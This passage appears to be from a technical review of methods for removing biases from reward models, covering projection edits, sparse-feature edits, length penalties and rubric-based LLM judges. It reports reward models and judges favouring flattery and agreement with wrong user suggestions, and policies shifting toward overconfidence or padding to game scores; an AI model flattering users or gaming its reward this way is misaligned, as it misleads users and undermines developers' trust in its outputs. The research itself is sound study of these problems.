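They then subtract the part of each hidden state that lies along this direction, an operation called projection:

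$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p.$$

A strength $\alpha$ of 1 removes that part completely. Putting $h'$ into the formula for the reward gives

$$r' = r - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)(w \cdot p),$$

so the correction grows with the amount of the feature in the response and with the weight that the reward head gives it.

For example, suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, one for correctness and one for wordiness, with weights of 1 and −0.5. A concise correct answer (3, 1) would score 2.5, a wordy correct answer (3, 3) would score 1.5, and a concise wrong answer (2.2, 1) would score 1.7, beating the wordy correct one. Removing the second number changes the scores to 3, 3 and 2.2. Correctness and wordiness are rarely this separate in a real network, and the method works only as well as they can be separated.

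The paper applies this to five reward models: three from the Skywork-V2 family, one from Ai2, and an older one from OpenAssistant built on a small language model called DeBERTa.

### Length, hedging and position

To test length, the researchers had a Llama model write correct and incorrect solutions of similar length to school maths problems. The model then rewrote each correct solution to be wordier, which raised the average length from 171 to 477 words. A reward model should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct solution is the original or the wordier version.

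| Reward model | Concise correct solution, before and after | Wordy correct solution, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| Ai2 Llama 8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-V2 Llama 8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

The older model, DeBERTa, has the familiar taste for length. It can't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones when their lengths are similar, but it usually picks the correct solution when it is the longer one. The four newer models prefer shorter solutions. Their developers had curated the training data to discourage verbosity, and seem to have overcorrected. Projection closed most of the gap in three of the newer models, but the change in the fourth, Skywork's Llama model, was not significant.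 In DeBERTa, projection removed the taste for length and left accuracy slightly below chance, because length was the only useful thing the model had been measuring.

The Llama model that wrote the wordy versions may also have added mistakes or clutter, which a reader could reasonably penalize. The direction $p$ comes from comparing the originals with these versions, so removing it could remove a fair objection to padding along with the unfair one.

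To test hedging, the researchers took questions from four benchmarks and compared a plain answer with the same answer preceded by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Hedging the correct answer reduced how often the reward models chose it over a plain wrong answer by 22.6 percentage points on average. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. Projection brought the drop close to zero in all five models.

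Before the edit, the newer models nearly always preferred a plain statement of a correct answer to a hedged one, even on questions they got wrong. Afterwards, averaged over the four benchmarks, all five preferred the plain version on questions they got right and the hedged version on questions they got wrong. Their hidden states apparently contained some information about their own reliability, which the general bias against hedging had masked.

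A related test shows how much the strength of the edit matters. The researchers added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to each correct answer. They then measured the correlation between the label a reward model preferred and whether that model had got the question right. A higher correlation is better.

| Reward model | No edit | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
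| Ai2 Llama 8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Skywork-V2 Llama 8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.00 |

Full removal doubled the correlation for one model and eliminated most of it for the other two. A strength above 1 reverses a taste rather than removing it more thoroughly. Developers therefore need labelled examples to choose the strength for each reward model.

The reward models also favoured answers based on their position in a list of options. Projection only partly corrected this. On multiple-choice maths questions, it cut the spread in DeBERTa's accuracy across positions from 27.7 points to 4.3, but left Skywork's Llama model at about 7.7. This bias probably matters less in ordinary conversation, where users rarely list options.

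### Side effects of the projection

Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% after the length edit. The researchers consider a loss of less than five points acceptable, which is generous because about five points separate the top five models on the leaderboard. However, none of the actual losses exceeded 2.3 points.

A correction built from maths problems can move rewards in the wrong direction on other prompts. The Ai2 model gives lower rewards to wordy maths solutions, but on RewardBench 2's broader prompts its rewards already rose with length, and the edit raised the correlation between reward and length from 0.37 to 0.44. This isn't necessarily a new bias, since longer answers may deserve higher scores there, but it wasn't the aim of the edit.

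For best-of-n sampling on general instructions, the researchers built a new direction from similar prompts. With 64 responses per prompt, the average absolute correlation between length and reward fell from 0.10 to 0.04. For four of the five reward models, the edited model's selections won more than half of length-adjusted comparisons with the unedited model's selections, but for Ai2's model they won only 46%. On maths problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. All of that gain came from the DeBERTa model, as the other four changed by 0.2 points or less.

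### Flattery and the styles of particular models

Flattery is harder to remove. The researchers added "I think the answer is…" to questions, followed by a wrong answer. The reward models then favoured agreeing with the user on 24% to 63% of the questions that they otherwise got right. The researchers built a direction for agreement and removed it, with these results for one Skywork model on one benchmark:

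| Skywork-V2 Qwen 8B on BigBench | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a wrong suggestion on a question it had got right | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Accepts a correct suggestion on a question it had got wrong | 57.0% | 16.8% |

The edit removed more helpful agreement than harmful agreement. For the Ai2 model on maths questions, it cut helpful agreement from 96% to 28% and raised harmful agreement from 76% to 89%. The developer wants the reward to depend on whether the user is right, and removing agreement as a whole can't achieve that. A simple classifier could often barely distinguish the hidden states for the two kinds of agreement, scoring 0.49 to 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing. It scored 0.84 to 1.00 when distinguishing those for concise and wordy solutions.

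The paper also reports that reward models favour the styles of particular language models. The researchers measured how much more probable a response was under one language model than under nine others, then correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but all five reward models favoured text typical of one Qwen model (0.18 to 0.37). Some of this may reflect quality rather than style, since two of the Skywork models most heavily penalised text typical of the old Llama 2 models.

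The paper describes this taste as too complex for a linear edit, but the evidence for this is weaker than it is for flattery. In four of the five reward models, removing one direction left a classifier almost unable to recognise the styles, much as it did for length.

### Finer edits

Several groups have tried to edit smaller parts of the network. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran 500 Markdown responses and plain-text copies through a reward model and used sparse autoencoders to find features that Markdown reliably activated. Most of these features were in the first few layers, and one responded to the asterisks that mark bold text. The researchers then set ten such features to zero whenever the model scored a response.

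*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) presents CIRM, a method that finds the neurons most correlated with length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and words repeated from the prompt. It then fixes each neuron at its median value, as if every response had a typical amount of these features. The paper compares CIRM with a length penalty and with a regression that estimates the effect of length and subtracts it.

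Both papers use RM-Bench, where style favours the correct response in the easy comparisons and the incorrect one in the hard ones.

| Method | Reward model | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SteerRM | Average of six based on Llama | 88.1% → 83.0% | 46.2% → 53.5% |
| CIRM | GRM 2B | 86.7% → 86.2% | 45.7% → 47.6% |
| CIRM | FsfairX 7B | 88.4% → 89.0% | 49.8% → 49.0% |
| Length penalty | FsfairX 7B | 88.4% → 82.4% | 49.8% → 59.6% |
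| Regression on length | FsfairX 7B | 88.4% → 59.6% | 49.8% → 80.1% |

SteerRM narrowed the accuracy gap between easy and hard comparisons from about 42 points to 30, so most of the taste for style remained. Accuracy on easy comparisons fell, as expected, because style now helps the reward model less in choosing the right answer. When both responses had the same style, accuracy fell by only one point.

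The projection in *One Bias After Another* worked without sparse features, although Sun and colleagues argue that they are necessary for this kind of repair. When Sun and colleagues tried doing without sparse features, they subtracted the average difference between Markdown and plain text from the hidden states at each layer they edited, and overall accuracy fell to between 48% and 60%. But that method repeatedly subtracts the same amount from every response, even one in plain text, whereas the projection subtracts only what is present, once, at the end.

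Shinoda and colleagues say CIRM avoids the trade-off between easy and hard comparisons. It seems to do so mainly by changing very little. In FsfairX it altered about 1,900 of 2.2 million neurons, and a Llama model trained on the edited model's choices wrote answers only 1% shorter. The paper also reports that the small edited reward models trained policies about as well as a 70-billion-parameter one, but FsfairX already matched the larger model on the unadjusted win rate before the edit.

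A more drastic approach builds the sparse features into the reward model from the start. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, cut a Llama model off at its middle layer, attached a sparse autoencoder there and computed the reward as

$$r = \sum_i w_i z_i,$$

where $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $w_i$ its learned weight. GPT-4o then described the features from texts that activated them. A developer who dislikes a taste can change one weight, which affects only responses in which that feature is active. The descriptions are broad, however. One feature covers both calculations and programming, so changing its weight would affect both. The approach also requires training a new reward model.

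### Choosing the edit automatically

All of the edits above need someone to decide in advance which tastes to remove. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, prepare corrections for attributes such as length, formatting, confidence, hedging, flattery and emojis, then choose among them for each new set of responses. They change only the weights of the reward head:

$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w \cdot C}{C \cdot C}\,C.$$

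This is the same operation as the projection, with $\lambda$ in place of $\alpha$. The direction $C$ describes how the hidden state tends to change as the attribute increases across the training data. For each attribute, the method picks the strength that changes rewards most without lowering accuracy on held-out preference pairs by more than a set amount. For a new dataset, it ranks the attributes by how strongly the reward varies with them and by how much each correction would change the scores. This ranking doesn't require data on which responses people preferred.

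| Test | Original | After retraining (best baseline) | After combined edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard comparisons | 52.5% | 56.8% | 60.8% |
| Arena pairs where style conflicts with the human choice | 32.8% | 37.6% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.9% |

The figures are averages over five reward models. The largest gain, 18 points on the Arena pairs, only raises the models to chance accuracy. In the first two tests, style always favours the wrong response, so a reward model that had been overcorrected and now penalised elaborate style would also score well. The limit on lost accuracy partly guards against this, but measuring accuracy on easy comparisons would detect the overcorrection directly.

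The study also trained policies, which few repair studies do. When a small Qwen policy was trained with the original version of one reward model, its answers grew from 274 words to 331. With the edited version, they averaged 285 words, and Claude Sonnet 5, acting as judge, rated them higher (4.53 out of 10, compared with 4.29). A Llama policy's answers were also shorter and less flattering with the edited reward model, but no better. These results are encouraging, but the policies were trained with only one reward model and its edited version.

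### Overcorrection and displaced tastes

The regression on length in the RM-Bench table clearly overcorrected. FsfairX did much better before the regression when the correct response had the elaborate style, and much better afterwards when the incorrect response had it. Sun and colleagues produced a milder reversal when they applied features found in a Skywork model to the Tulu 3 reward model. Accuracy on hard comparisons rose from 34% to 62%, but accuracy on easy ones fell from 92% to 54%, and the overall average dropped by 6.5 points.

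The usual measure of length bias pools responses to all prompts, so it can make a correction look successful despite such a reversal. *One Bias After Another* tested the same kind of regression on 512 prompts with 64 responses each. The average pooled correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-n sampling compares only responses to the same prompt, and within prompts the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. In the smallest Skywork model, the within-prompt correlation went from +0.09 to −0.23.

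A repair can also work as intended and make something else worse. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy against a Skywork reward model and subtracted a penalty for each token:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100}.$$

They repeated the training with four random seeds for each of three penalties.

| Measure | No penalty (λ = 0) | Strongest penalty (λ = 8) |
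|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong (0.5 is guessing) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, and flattery didn't change significantly. Without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the rise in confidence and the loss of trivia accuracy. The researchers call this reward bias substitution, because one unwanted behavior replaced another. One likely reason is that hedging adds words, which the penalty discourages. But the rise in confidence was small compared with the loss of accuracy, so the policy may also have answered worse because it had less room to work towards an answer.

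Lamparth and colleagues looked for the same problem in 30 published works on repairing biases. Five showed real quality falling in at least one setting, though two of these did so only when the researchers retested the methods. Twelve others showed that trained policies improved, but did not report enough about other unwanted features to rule out a new bias. The rest did not measure the effect on a policy's real quality. None of the 30 measured whether the policy had become more confident.

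### Written criteria and LLM judges

A developer can also replace learned preferences with written principles or a rubric that an LLM judge applies. Anyone can read the rubric. The developer can include a rule that length earns no credit, and can change a criterion without collecting new data. A criterion such as "states the maximum daily dose" leaves little room for the judge's taste to influence the result.

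Criteria such as "clear" or "suitably warm" leave more room for interpretation, so the judge's own tastes can decide the result. The LLM judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested favoured flattery far more often than people did, and vague answers more often too. An explicit rule against flattery might have changed that result, but developers need to know about a taste before they can write a rule against it.

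A rubric can create a taste for length that neither the raters nor the judge had. Suppose it lists ten points that a good answer might cover. An answer that covers only the six that matter to this user scores 6, while a longer one that covers nine scores 9. The judge has applied the rubric correctly, but a policy trained on these scores learns to cover every point, whether or not it matters to the user.

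Of the four premises, written criteria remove the one about what raters' choices express. The judge must still interpret the stated values and apply them, even to responses unlike any the developer has tested, and this is difficult when principles conflict. Lamparth and colleagues' proof that a fixed test set can't certify a repair also covers rubric scores. So the problem moves to the judge, though a written rule is much easier to inspect and correct than a weight in a network.

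### Who decides which tastes to change

A developer can remove a reward model's taste for triple spaces or invented facts without consulting anyone, because no reader wants them. A reward model also shouldn't score an answer lower for naming a minority group, so the developer should aim for equal scores even if raters' choices favour unequal ones.

Lists are harder because many people like them. Projection at full strength aims for no preference at all, whereas Bharadwaj and colleagues use people's own preference as the target. Suppose a reward model gives lists 1.39 extra reward, but people choose them in only 60% of otherwise equal pairs, which corresponds to a gap of 0.4. The edit should then remove about 71% of the taste:

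$$\alpha = \frac{1.39 - 0.4}{1.39} \approx 0.71.$$

This correct target may still not produce the behaviour people want, because optimisation can make a habit far more common even when the gap is only 0.4. A developer who wants lists to stay about as common as they were before training would have to aim for a gap of zero, although raters like them.

When Movva and colleagues reversed LMArena votes against refusals, they replaced the voters' standard with their own. After they recalculated the site's ranking of language models with the reversed labels, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 Elo points. A 50-point lead predicts winning about 57% of comparisons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. Overruling the voters seems justified when an answer could harm someone else, but a developer who does this should disclose it, because the result no longer measures what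 users prefer.

Developers can leave other tastes to each user. Movva and colleagues tried this with the choice between lists and paragraphs, the feature Community Alignment's raters differed on most. They trained a general model on the choices of people who had rated few conversations. For each frequent rater, they then estimated a personal weight for this one feature from up to 16 conversations and kept every other weight the same. Predictions of that person's other choices improved by up to 1.1 points. The gain is small, but the method lets the developer decide which tastes users can adjust.

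One recommendation is to adapt to individual users only on low-risk features such as formatting. Adapting to someone's politics could leave them hearing only views they already hold. Flattery also seems a poor feature to personalize, even though people differ in how much they enjoy it. A system that learned this preference from thumbs-up votes would give the most flattery to the users who respond to it, and some of them may most need to hear that a plan is bad.
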